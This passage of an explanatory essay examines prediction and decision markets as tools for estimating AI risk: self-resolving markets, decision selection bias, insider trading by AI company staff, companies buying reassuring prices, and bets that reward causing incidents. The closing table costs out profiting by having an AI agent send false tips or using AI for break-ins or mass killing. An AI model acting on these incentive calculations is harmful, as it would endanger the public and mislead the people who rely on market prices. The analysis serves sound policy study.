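This is good evidence that people try harder when someone scores them against respected forecasters. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for extinction, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, and participants could look up plenty of data on the weather and oil prices. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 pandemic policies would affect deaths in the United States. The teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues thought the forecasters' recommendations held up well in hindsight. But the teams would also have agreed if everyone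 had read the same mistaken research.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if everyone expects the others to answer zero without thinking, because each person then does best by answering zero too. They show that a single forecaster who is known to work hard can prevent this, if everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this condition holds for extinction, where there is little evidence to find. They expect future forecasters to start from the 2022 tournament's published medians and make small adjustments. The result would measure what forecasters expect other respected forecasters to say.

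A self-resolving market applies the same idea to trading. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people give their probabilities one after another, and each can see all the earlier answers. After every answer there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last answer then takes the place of the truth. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else gets a score based on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one:

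score = *f* ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the previous answer, *q* is the person's own answer and *f* is the final one. Suppose Carol raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. If the market closes at 30%, she scores about 0.13. If later forecasters reject her evidence and it closes at 10%, she scores about −0.04. If everybody just repeats 10%, nobody earns anything except the flat fee.

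Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that everyone is rational, starts from the same beliefs and has evidence that is independent of other people's, given the true answer. These conditions are hard to meet for a question about AI extinction, because people start from very different beliefs and many have read the same few arguments.

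The experiments so far are encouraging but limited. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that self-resolving markets had practically the same average accuracy as otherwise identical ordinary markets. An earlier paper with nearly the same title, *Self-resolving information markets* (2018), also found in a laboratory experiment that people could trade very similarly in both kinds of market. Srinivasan and colleagues say the evidence is sparse and mixed for the wider group of methods that pay people without checking the truth.

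*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and compares a self-resolving market to a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives its contracts a value. It discusses a market on scientific replications that correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications were taking too long, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market's accuracy is not evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

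In a simple version that pays everyone according to the closing price, an AI company could buy NO on a catastrophe until the YES price was close to zero and then collect its winnings. Traders who thought the company was wrong would have to outspend it before the market closed, whereas in an ordinary market they could bet against it and wait for the outcome.

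## Can a market show whether a safety measure works?

A regulator who trusts a market's 8% estimate of the chance of a serious AI incident still has to decide what to do about it. That requires knowing how much the risk would fall if, for example, the company paused training or checked its customers' identities. GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) records Hanson's similar observation that many businesses have a department that produces forecasts, but the people in charge don't always know how to act on them.

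People sometimes estimate a decision's effect from ordinary market prices. In July 2026, Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* estimated that the candidate Graham Platner was reducing the Democrats' chance of winning an election by about 10 percentage points, based on how their price moved with the price of Platner dropping out. For example, if the chance of Platner leaving rises by 30 points and the Democrats' chance rises by 3, the estimated effect of his leaving is 3/30, or 10 points. This assumes that the news behind the price changes affected the Democrats' chances only by making Platner more likely to leave. A scandal involving the whole party would break this assumption because it could also affect their chances directly.

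### Two markets, one for each choice

Hanson's solution is a decision market, a pair of conditional markets. In both, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an AI incident happens. The exchange cancels every trade and returns the money in the first market if the company doesn't pause, and in the second if it does. If the contract costs 4 cents in the first market and 8 cents in the second, pausing seems to halve the risk.

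*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007) explains how an exchange can get the same figures without cancelling anything. It can sell one contract that pays $1 if the company pauses and another that pays $1 if the company pauses and an incident happens. If they cost 25 cents and 1 cent, the implied chance of an incident given a pause is 1/25, or 4%. The Pentagon project that Hanson helped to design would have used this method to estimate how events in the Middle East depended on American policy.

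In its full form, futarchy would use such prices to govern a country. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and any proposal that traders clearly expected to raise it would become law. Hanson also describes a version for companies. The board would have to dismiss the chief executive if, for 90% of the last week of a quarter, buyers were offering more for the company's shares in the "dismiss" market than sellers were asking in the "keep" market.

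### How a helpful pause can look harmful

Suppose 20% of new AI systems are dangerous. Companies test their systems privately, and pause in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. A pause halves the risk of an incident, from 30% to 15% for a dangerous system and from 2% to 1% for a harmless one. Out of 1,000 systems, we would expect:

| Type of system | Number | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
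| Dangerous, company pauses | 180 | 180 × 15% = 27 |
| Harmless, company pauses | 80 | 80 × 1% = 0.8 |
| Dangerous, company carries on | 20 | 20 × 30% = 6 |
| Harmless, company carries on | 720 | 720 × 2% = 14.4 |

Traders who know these figures, but not which systems are dangerous, will pay 10.7 cents (27.8 / 260) in the pause market and 2.8 cents (20.4 / 740) in the other. Pausing would halve the number of incidents, from 76 if no company paused to 38 if every company did, but a journalist comparing the two prices could report that it nearly quadruples the risk.

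Both prices are correct. An incident is more likely at a company that has paused, because companies usually pause when they have found something alarming. The gap between the prices therefore doesn't measure the effect of pausing.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares this to a problem in medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little. Similarly, a market on nuclear war conditional on Donald Trump enforcing a no-fly zone over Ukraine would partly measure what such an order revealed about his mood.

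Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. It arises when the people making the decision know something that traders don't. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting decision-makers trade or telling traders what they know, and announcing exactly when the decision will be made so that traders needn't worry about information that arrives later. If the companies in the example published their test results first, traders would pay 15 cents with a pause and 30 cents without one for a dangerous system, and 1 cent and 2 cents for a harmless one, so the prices would correctly show how much the pause helps.

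In his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*, Hanson judged that the bias seemed to reverse the advice only in uncommon cases. Such cases may be more common in AI safety, where companies have private test results and a strong reason to act on them. Publishing the results would be difficult if they described how to make a weapon or break into a network.

### Letting the prices decide

Dynomight argues that the problem would remain even if the company promised to do whatever the prices recommended, and so could no longer act on private information. The argument uses two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. An organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancel trades on the other coin.

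Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay almost $1 for coin B if they expect to find out which kind of coin it is before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will stay high and they will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, and Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* reports that traders did price B far above A. The prices were right when the market closed because Bailey had revealed the truth about coin B a day earlier.

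Dynomight then proposed a version in which the error could last until the end. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B. Trading is therefore as likely to end before the truth comes out as after. Consider a trade on coin B:

- it stands if trading ends first (50%), or if the truth comes out first and the coin is always heads (50% × 59% = 29.5%), a total of 79.5%
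- it pays $1 in 59% of cases, whenever the coin is always heads
- it is therefore worth 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents

If trading ends before the truth is revealed, the organiser will flip coin B, the worse coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but by the same arithmetic traders would pay more for coin B even if its chance of heads were 43%.

Hanson agrees that nobody should naively rely on such prices. He says the problem is that information may arrive after traders set a price but before somebody decides. He proposes splitting the decision into steps. Just before each possible closing time, traders would compare flipping A, flipping B and waiting. No news could arrive between the price and the choice, so coin B would trade at 59 cents. This seems a good solution for coins, but a company worried about its AI system would find it harder to use, because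 test results and warnings may arrive at any hour.

Cancelled trades also create a way to profit from lying. Suppose a company will adopt whichever of two monitoring systems traders think more likely to prevent a break-in. The prices are 79 cents for system A and 40 cents for system B. Carol, trading last, knows that the true figures are 80% and 75%. If the company runs each market with Hanson's LMSR and sets *b* to $1,000, she has two choices:

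- if she moves both prices to the true figures, the company adopts A and cancels her trades on B, and she expects to gain about 30 cents
- if she pushes A down to 70 cents and B up to 75 cents, the company adopts B and cancels her trades on A, and she expects to gain about $253

Carol doesn't care which system the company uses, but she earns far more by steering it to the worse one. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) credits Othman and Sandholm with showing that such opportunities exist in some types of decision market.

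Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can fix the problem as long as the exchange always cancels trades when the price is below some threshold. Traders' beliefs about the cancelled cases can't affect their earnings, so two traders who disagree only about those cases will make the same bids.

### Deciding some cases by lottery

Medical researchers measure a treatment's effect by giving it to people chosen at random, and a company could do the same with a pause. Suppose it selects 10% of cases by lottery and flips a coin in each to decide whether to pause. If the exchange cancels trades in all the other cases, the company's private information no longer distorts the prices. In the earlier example, the prices would be 3.8 cents with a pause and 7.6 cents without, which correctly shows that pausing halves the risk.

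A lottery is also the only complete protection against lies like Carol's. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, starts from the fact that only forecasts about the chosen option can be scored. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) summarises their theorem as showing that honest forecasts are always a trader's best strategy if and only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen.

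*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that, to make up for cancelled trades, a winning contract should pay $1 divided by the probability that the company would choose that option. If the company adopts system B only 5% of the time, a winning contract on B should pay $20. Carol could then expect to make $253 by correcting B's price, even if the company would probably adopt A. If she pushed A's price down to 70 cents, she would expect to lose $25.

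Such a market needs much more money. If a coin toss decides 10% of cases, each of the two markets counts only 5% of the time. Carol's $1,609 bet against an overpriced event, from which she expected to gain $368, would earn her only $18 on average. To restore her reward, the sponsor would have to make the market twenty times as large. Carol would need to put up about $32,200, and the sponsor's maximum loss would rise from $693 to about $13,900, although its average loss would not change.

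The lottery also means sometimes choosing the option that traders think is worse. Hanson tries to limit this harm by randomly rejecting only about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. He reasons that occasionally skipping a good change does less harm than making a bad one. This reasoning fails when the change is a safety measure. In the example, skipping a planned pause would raise the average incident risk from 10.7% to 21.4%. It would be safer to randomly pause a few of the systems that companies did not plan to pause. This would take time and money but reduce the paused systems' risk from 2.8% to 1.4%.

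A reader of Hanson's blog noticed that the market must also count only the cases decided by lottery. In the example, if companies skipped 5% of planned pauses by lottery but the exchange mixed these cases with all the others, the price without a pause would rise only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents, and pausing would still look harmful.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes a way to avoid the lottery. The decision-maker keeps one piece of evidence secret, such as the result of an unpublished safety test, and pays forecasters for predicting it. Their pay doesn't depend on the decision, so the decision-maker can always choose the best option. In simulations, forecasters trained this way did about as well as someone with all their evidence. But the method assumes that each forecaster's evidence is independent. Also, a company that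 wrote its own test could choose one its system would pass.

### What happens when people try it

Few experiments have tested decision markets. ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, found only two earlier studies with human subjects, and both suggested that the markets might combine information poorly. In ElKashef's laboratory experiment, people received private clues about the contents of two urns and traded under different rules for choosing between them. Prices reflected the scattered clues, and their accuracy depended on whether the rule gave traders a reason to be honest. This supports the theory, but urns are much simpler than AI systems.

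Decision-makers may not use a market's prices even when they are accurate. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, participants played managers who could base decisions on a market price. When some traders had a reason to manipulate the price, managers relied on it less than they should have. Suspecting manipulation led them to make worse decisions even when there was none. An AI company that rejected a market's forecast could exploit this distrust by raising doubts about who had been trading.

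Metaculus asks conditional questions in pairs, one about what happens if a condition is met and one about what happens if it isn't. The answers have the same selection problem as market prices. A forecaster who thinks governments regulate AI when it looks dangerous should give disaster a higher probability with regulation than without it, even if the regulation helps.

Some cryptocurrency organisations let market prices decide whether a proposal passes. People trade the organisation's own token in two markets. Trades in the first count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is higher in the first market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can create such a price gap without making the organisation more valuable. It concludes that the system can't yet run without people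 screening the proposals. A large holder could, for example, threaten to sell every token if a proposal fails. Traders would rightly pay less in the "fail" market, and the proposal might pass because of the threat. An AI company could undermine a safety rule in a similar way by threatening to dismiss its safety staff if the rule passed.

One small trial avoided these problems by asking traders to predict the results of randomised experiments. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on possible self-experiments, two of which its writer then ran, on vitamin D₃ and on the Pomodoro method of working in timed bursts. The title is partly a joke, and the text describes the calculation behind it as "very bad statistical practice". Two results are too few to show whether the markets were accurate, but the design is sound because a randomised experiment measures cause and effect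 whatever traders believe.

### When a high price prevents the incident

A regulator could instead use an ordinary market as an alarm, and order a pause whenever the price of an incident contract passes 10 cents. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of causing an incident, and a pause would cut this to 3%. If traders expect a pause, they will pay only 3 cents, which is too little to trigger one. If they don't expect a pause, they will pay 30 cents, which triggers it. No price matches the risk that would remain after the regulator responded to it, so the price might hover around 10 cents while traders guess whether there will be a pause.

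The alarm works better when the pause is less effective. If pausing only cut the risk from 30% to 15%, traders who expected a pause would still pay 15 cents, and the regulator would order the pause.

The economists Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). They had in mind company directors and bank supervisors who watch the prices of a firm's shares or bonds to decide when to step in. Traders anticipate the intervention, which makes the price less informative. Suppose the AI regulator has no fixed trigger and wants to pause any system with a risk above 10%, and that pausing always cuts the risk to a tenth. A price of 3 cents could then mean either of two things:

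- the risk is 3%, and traders expect the regulator to leave the system alone
- the risk is 30%, and traders expect the regulator to pause it

Bond and colleagues concluded that prices and the regulator's own information complement each other. A regulator whose tests can distinguish even roughly between a 30% risk and a 3% risk can learn the exact figure from the price. A regulator that has cut its testing budget because a market seems to replace testing can't tell the two cases apart. A second contract, on whether the regulator will order a pause, could help. If it traded near $1 while the incident contract traded at 3 cents, traders would evidently think the system was dangerous.

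The regulator could also use a conditional contract, in which the exchange cancels all trades if the company pauses. Its price would stay at 30 cents however likely a pause became. But if Carol discovered the danger and her trades triggered the pause, she would earn nothing for the discovery. A sponsor could reward her separately for the warning, but would then need another way to check that she was right.

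Abaluck's AI forecasters, which don't need to profit from trading, would make conditional forecasts of this kind. Abaluck distinguishes these from counterfactual forecasts, which estimate how the risk would change if a regulator tried a particular measure. Counterfactual forecasts would be more useful in principle, but they depend heavily on the details of the measure. A forecast of a 30% risk if a company carries on as planned is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show whether to pause training, restrict access or demand better security.

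### Safety decisions that suit these markets

Decision markets are poorly suited to deciding whether to pause training of a leading AI model. Such decisions are rare and usually depend on secret evidence, and a company that thinks its model is dangerous should not choose at random whether to continue. Prices could still be of some use if the company published its test results, set a time for the decision and used only the prices from just before it. Geodesic's choice of research projects came closer to suiting a decision market because choosing at random among similar projects would have harmed nobody, although Geodesic decided not to do so.

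Markets are best suited to small safeguards that a company can test many times, such as monitoring software or a rule that an AI agent must ask a person before it submits a form. Suppose a company has 50 ideas for reducing unauthorised actions by its agents but can afford to test only five. It could open a market for each idea on what a trial would find, then choose five by a lottery that gave better odds to the ideas with the best forecasts. In each trial, it would apply the safeguard to a random half of the agents and count the unauthorised actions in both halves.

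The company would cancel the trades on the other 45 ideas but keep their prices as estimates of what the trials would have found. The five results would give some indication of how far to trust those estimates, and further rounds would add to it. The method works only for failures common enough to count within a few weeks. A company could not run such a trial with engineered pandemics as the outcome, but it could test how often a safeguard against them stopped hired experts from getting dangerous instructions.

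## What happens when AI companies and their staff can trade?

People who run safety tests would be among the best-informed traders in any market on AI risk, and most of them work for the company whose model they are testing. Suppose Erin, a safety engineer, learns from an unpublished test that her company's new model has about a 40% chance of causing a serious incident this year. A public contract that pays $1 if such an incident happens trades at 5 cents. She buys 5,000 contracts at an average of 20 cents, for $1,000, and stops when the price reaches 40 cents. Her expected payout is 0.40 × $5,000 = $2,000, for an expected profit of $1,000.

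Anyone who looks up the price now has a far better estimate of the danger. But Erin has used her employer's confidential information for her own gain, and her profit comes from people who sold to her without knowing about the test.

### What staff have bet on so far

In February 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for having, in its words, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets" (Wired, cited in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). Wired reported that this was the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI did not name the employee or disclose the bets.

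Polymarket's trades are public, but the traders' names are not. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, examined bets on OpenAI and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes 13 new wallets that bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Another new wallet made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return after the board removed him as chief executive in November 2023, then stopped trading. This pattern suggests that secrets leaked but doesn't prove it, because outsiders can sometimes guess a launch date from public hints, and one person could own all 13 wallets.

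The evidence in the Google case is more detailed. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he looked up confidential search data, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made a profit of about $1.2 million. One bet was that the singer d4vd would be the most searched person on Google that year. Polymarket's traders had given this almost no chance, according to the complaint quoted in ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). Google said that he had used a tool available to all its employees, so thousands of others could presumably have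 made the same bet.

All these bets concerned launches, rankings or Altman's job. They show that technology workers will trade on secrets for money, but not that they would trade on a safety problem. The public gained little from them, since learning a browser's launch date a few hours early helps hardly anyone. Early news of a safety failure could help the public much more. In the Philadelphia case, 11 days passed between Anthropic's discovery of the false tip and the public announcement. If an exchange had listed a contract on such incidents, an employee's trades could have raised its price during that time.

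### What the rules allow

Few employers were ready for this. In March 2026 Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses about their policies, and *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception, having recently added a clear ban on using confidential information to bet. By November, Apple had restricted its staff's trading too, as AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported, and at least half of the largest US banks had some limit, according to Haque (2026), in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*

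These rules vary in strictness. Goldman Sachs bans bets on financial markets and political events that could create a conflict of interest, but lets staff bet on sports and entertainment, according to Reuters' *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say*. Bug.hr's *Trgovanje povlaštenim informacijama* reports that the investment firm Federated Hermes forbids employees even to hold an account. An AI company trying to keep its secrets would probably find a total ban easier to enforce, because it wouldn't have to prove what an employee knew.

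Polymarket rewrote its own rules on 23 March 2026, for both its offshore exchange and its American one. PYMNTS's *Polymarket Updates Rulebook to Block Insider Bets* lists three bans:

- trading on confidential information when this breaks a duty of trust to somebody else
- trading on a tip from a person who would not have been allowed to make the trade
- trading on an event that the trader has enough authority or influence to affect

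Erin's trade breaks the first rule. Her brother would break the second if she told him about the test and he bought the contracts knowing that she couldn't trade herself. The third would bar her chief executive from betting on whether the company will pause training, even without any secret information.

Kalshi has a better chance of catching insiders because it knows who its customers are. Bug.hr reports that Kalshi asks anyone betting on sensitive corporate questions to state their employer. Kalshi has also punished an editor who worked for the YouTuber MrBeast and bet on forthcoming videos. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* gives the penalty as a two-year suspension and $20,397.58, of which $5,397.58 was profits and $15,000 was a fine. A fine of about three times the profit deters only people who think they have at least a 25% chance of being caught. Someone with a 10% chance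 would expect to keep 0.9 × $5,398 = $4,858 and pay 0.1 × $15,000 = $1,500, for an expected gain of $3,358 before counting the risk to their job.

Federal law is less settled. American courts recognise two kinds of insider trading. In the first, a company's insiders cheat the shareholders they are supposed to serve. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that this rarely fits event contracts because they have no shareholders. Prosecutors are relying on the second kind, misappropriation, in which someone secretly trades on information that a person or employer trusted them with.

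The employer's permission therefore matters. Commodity law has never required everyone in a market to know the same things. A grain company may trade wheat futures on its private estimate of the harvest, and according to JD Supra, such information has long helped make futures prices accurate. If Erin's employer had openly allowed her to trade on test results, it would be hard to argue that she had stolen them. The exchange's rules could still bar her from trading, as Kalshi's do in its pause contract.

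The government mostly won the first ruling on the question. On 26 October 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss charges against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the misappropriation theory but left for trial whether the contracts were "swaps", a class of financial contract that commodity law covers. Spagnuolo's lawyers have raised the same issue. According to TecnoAndroid's *Polymarket, la difesa dell'ingegnere Google*, they say he was merely gambling, and that if a bet on Google's most-searched person is a swap, so is a charity raffle. They also argue that American law doesn't apply to trades made from Zurich.

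This defence would probably not help an AI engineer much. The legal definition of a swap includes contracts on events with potential economic consequences, and a cyberattack that shuts a hospital fits that definition far more easily than a list of popular searches does. The wire fraud charges also don't depend on the definition.

Erin probably couldn't defend her trade as whistleblowing. American whistleblower laws generally protect people who report a danger or a crime to somebody able to act on it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, protects safety staff who take evidence of a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. By anonymously buying 5,000 contracts, Erin reported nothing to anyone, and her profit would make the purchase hard to present as a public service. If she also reported the test result through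 a protected channel, the law might protect the report but still leave her liable for the trade.

An employee who wants to warn people has little reason to trade on what she knows instead of reporting it. A report can include the test results and explain what went wrong, while a price jump from 5 to 40 cents is only a sign that someone is worried. Trading is more attractive to an employee who doesn't trust the authorities or who wants the money.

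### The case for letting insiders trade, and the case against

The argument for allowing insiders to trade is that they make prices more accurate, and sooner. Banning them defeats much of the purpose of a market that a sponsor funds to learn about AI risk. People who only read the price lose nothing when an insider trades, and there could be millions of them for every trader who loses money.

The losses can still ruin the market. The market maker who sold to Carol at 14 cents needed eight uninformed buyers to recover the loss on each contract. If the buyer is an insider who already knows the event has happened, the market maker needs 43. AI safety markets don't have 43 uninformed buyers for each insider, so market makers would probably leave, and Erin would have nobody to trade with.

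A subsidised market avoids part of this problem. With Hanson's LMSR, the money Erin wins from the formula comes from a sponsor who wanted to pay for what she knows. Traders who bet against her would still lose money and might not return.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Companies might hide test results from their own staff, and the public can't learn from a price that a model is dangerous without rivals and criminals learning it too. If the price of a contract on AI-designed pathogens jumped, for example, some of them might look for the model's ability to design pathogens.

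Trading also gives staff a financial interest in how the company handles a problem. Suppose a contract pays if Erin's company reports a serious incident by 31 December, and NO costs 30 cents. A colleague who prepares those reports could buy 10,000 NO contracts for $3,000 and collect $10,000 if the report was delayed until January. A delay of a few days would be easy to excuse. Similarly, an employee holding YES on a missed safety deadline would have a financial reason not to help meet it.

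On balance, letting insiders trade freely on today's exchanges looks like a poor way to learn about AI safety. It seems more promising for a company to let only named safety staff trade, limit their stakes, and exclude anyone who controls the outcome or when it is announced. But the company would then choose who may reveal bad news about it, so outsiders would want some check on that choice.

### Markets inside companies

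A company can avoid most of these legal problems by running a market for its own staff, as several of the AI proposals suggest. The employer has agreed to the trading, confidential information stays inside the company, and staff trade for play money or small prizes rather than other people's savings.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) provides the best evidence, from markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. Google's staff traded on subjects such as product launches and demand for its services, and Ford's staff traded on weekly car sales. At all three firms, market prices were more accurate than the forecasts of the company's own experts, with mean squared errors up to 25% lower. Even a 25% reduction in squared error would only lower a typical error of 10% to about 8.7%. But a market might add more at AI companies, because many of them have nobody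 estimating the probability of an accident, whereas Ford already had professionals forecasting its sales.

Traders in Google's markets overestimated the chances of outcomes that were good for the company. The same economists, in earlier work with Justin Wolfers, found that this optimism was stronger among new employees and when Google's share price had been rising. This is worrying for a market on AI safety, because leading AI companies have hired quickly and many of their staff own valuable shares. If prices in such a market implied a 3% chance of a serious incident, an outsider would have good reason to suspect that the real chance was higher.

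The bias shrank over time at Google, as experienced and successful traders bet against it and less skilled ones dropped out. A company would therefore do better to run a market for years, with questions that settle every few weeks, than to open one just before a launch.

Few companies have kept their markets running that long. Asterisk notes that trials at Google, Microsoft and intelligence agencies were all small and had mixed success. One difficulty is keeping people interested. Google's 2005 market and its successor both included plenty of entertaining questions to attract staff. Someone also has to write and settle the questions, usually on top of another job.

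According to Hanson, the markets closed because managers often don't want to know the answer. At Microsoft, the researcher Todd Proebsting opened a market on when a team would finish its software, and prices quickly showed that the team expected to miss the official date, which it did. A manager who has promised the board a date gains little from having the staff's doubts made public, and can no longer say that nobody saw the delay coming.

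The stakes would be higher at an AI company. If its staff gave a new model a 20% chance of causing a serious incident, and the company released it anyway and people were hurt, lawyers for the victims would ask for the market's records. A cautious company might decide it was safer not to have any. A regulator could counter this by requiring such markets, or by making their prices inadmissible in court if the company shared them with the regulator in time.

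Staff would also need to trust that their trades were anonymous. If only two of a market's 30 traders had seen a certain test, a sudden jump in the price would suggest that one of them had traded. The company could reduce this risk by having an outside organisation run the market and report only a daily price.

### Can a company buy a reassuring price?

An AI company may care much more about what a public price implies than about the money it loses by trading. Suppose the true chance of an incident with its model is 10%, and an LMSR with *b* = $1,000 correctly shows 10 cents. To push the price down to 2 cents, the company buys about 1,695 NO contracts for $1,609:

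- if no incident happens, it collects $1,695 and gains about $85
- if one happens, it loses the whole $1,609
- its expected loss is 0.1 × $1,609 − 0.9 × $85 ≈ $84

The company has made its model look five times safer at an average cost of $84. Nine times out of ten it will make a profit and can say it was right to trust its product. A sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by raising *b*. With *b* = $1 million, the expected loss is about $84,000, and the company has to put up $1.6 million. This would stop most individuals, but for a company worth $500 billion, a 0.01% change in value is worth $50 million.

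Moving the price can cost even less in an ordinary order book. In the market on an officially reported incident, Carol found buyers for only 200 contracts at 10 cents and 500 at 8 cents. If the true chance is 12%, a company that sold to all of them would receive $60 and expect to pay out $84, for an expected loss of $24. It could then offer to buy at 2 cents and sell at 4, and the site would display 3%.

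The new price would last only until somebody noticed it was wrong, which is the main argument that manipulation doesn't work for long. In the LMSR example, Carol could buy 1,695 YES contracts for $85 and move the price back to 10 cents. She would have a 10% chance of collecting $1,695, so she would expect to gain about $84, exactly what the company expects to lose. If the company pushed the price down again, she could repeat the trade and expect to gain another $84. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), Hanson and Ryan Oprea showed in a model that a manipulator can make prices more accurate, because the expected profit from trading against the manipulator gives other traders a reason to do more research.

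Laboratory results support the argument under some conditions. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave half the traders in an experimental market a bonus for raising the price. The others knew about the bonus, so they adjusted their own offers. Prices were about as accurate as usual. But in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) gave manipulators plenty of money and no reason to care about trading losses. They destroyed the market's ability to combine information and misled people who used its prices to make forecasts. A rich AI company trading in a small market resembles the manipulators in the second experiment more than those in the first.

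Results from real markets are also mixed. During the 2000 presidential campaign, the economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, and prices soon returned to their earlier levels. In 2012, one trader on the exchange Intrade lost roughly $4 million backing Mitt Romney and supplied about a third of the money bet on him in the campaign's final two weeks, according to an analysis by David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi. Nobody has established whether the trader wanted to influence the news or just believed Romney would win.

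In the largest test, *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold and recorded the prices every hour afterwards. Because they pushed each price up or down at random, later differences could not be due to news. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price.

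Manifold's users trade play money, so they have less reason than Carol to correct a mistake, and the result is probably worse than it would be on Kalshi. In other ways Manifold is a fair model for AI safety markets, which also have few traders and usually lack anything like election polls to check a price against.

Traders might mistake manipulation for inside knowledge. If the price of a contract on an incident falls from 10 cents to 2, an outsider may reasonably think somebody at the company has seen good test results, and leave the price alone or push it lower. Employees who know the results were bad are best able to correct the price, but the rules forbid them to trade. The rules also forbid the company's purchases, though it may be hard to prove who made them on Polymarket's offshore exchange. A sponsor could reduce the danger by publishing an independent forecast beside the market price,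 which would give outsiders a reason to question a sudden fall, and by requiring large traders to reveal who they are.

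## May bets on AI disasters be offered, and do they invite harm?

A company that buys NO contracts to reassure the public changes only the price, but someone who buys YES contracts could profit by causing the incident. Fear of this helped end the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon project that Robin Hanson helped design. It would have let people trade on the political stability, military activity and economic health of eight Middle Eastern countries, and on how American policy would affect them. A sample screen on its website also listed events such as the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as a government betting shop for terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

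Hanson replied that terrorist attacks had never been the market's main subject, and that nobody could have grown rich by causing one because traders would have staked only tens of dollars. This is a good answer to the fear that terrorists would profit. It doesn't answer the moral complaint that people shouldn't make money from other people's deaths, which applies equally to a one-dollar bet. Such small stakes would also have given experts little reason to do research.

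### What would it cost to cause the event?

In the order book for Ann and Ben's contract on an officially reported AI incident, somebody who bought everything on sale would get 1,400 contracts for $322. If they then caused an incident, they would collect $1,400, a profit of $1,078. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on the cost of causing the incident, the chance of being caught and the penalty. The figures below are invented, but the differences between them are realistic:

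| How to make a contract pay | Direct cost | Chance of being caught | Loss if caught | Profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get an AI agent to send a false tip to a public body | $100 | 10% | $5,000 | $600 |
| Leak an alarming test result | $0 | 20% | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Use AI to break into a company and do serious damage | $20,000 | 30% | $2 million | $620,000 |
| Use AI to kill thousands of people | $1 million | 90% | Life in prison | More than any AI safety contract is likely to pay |

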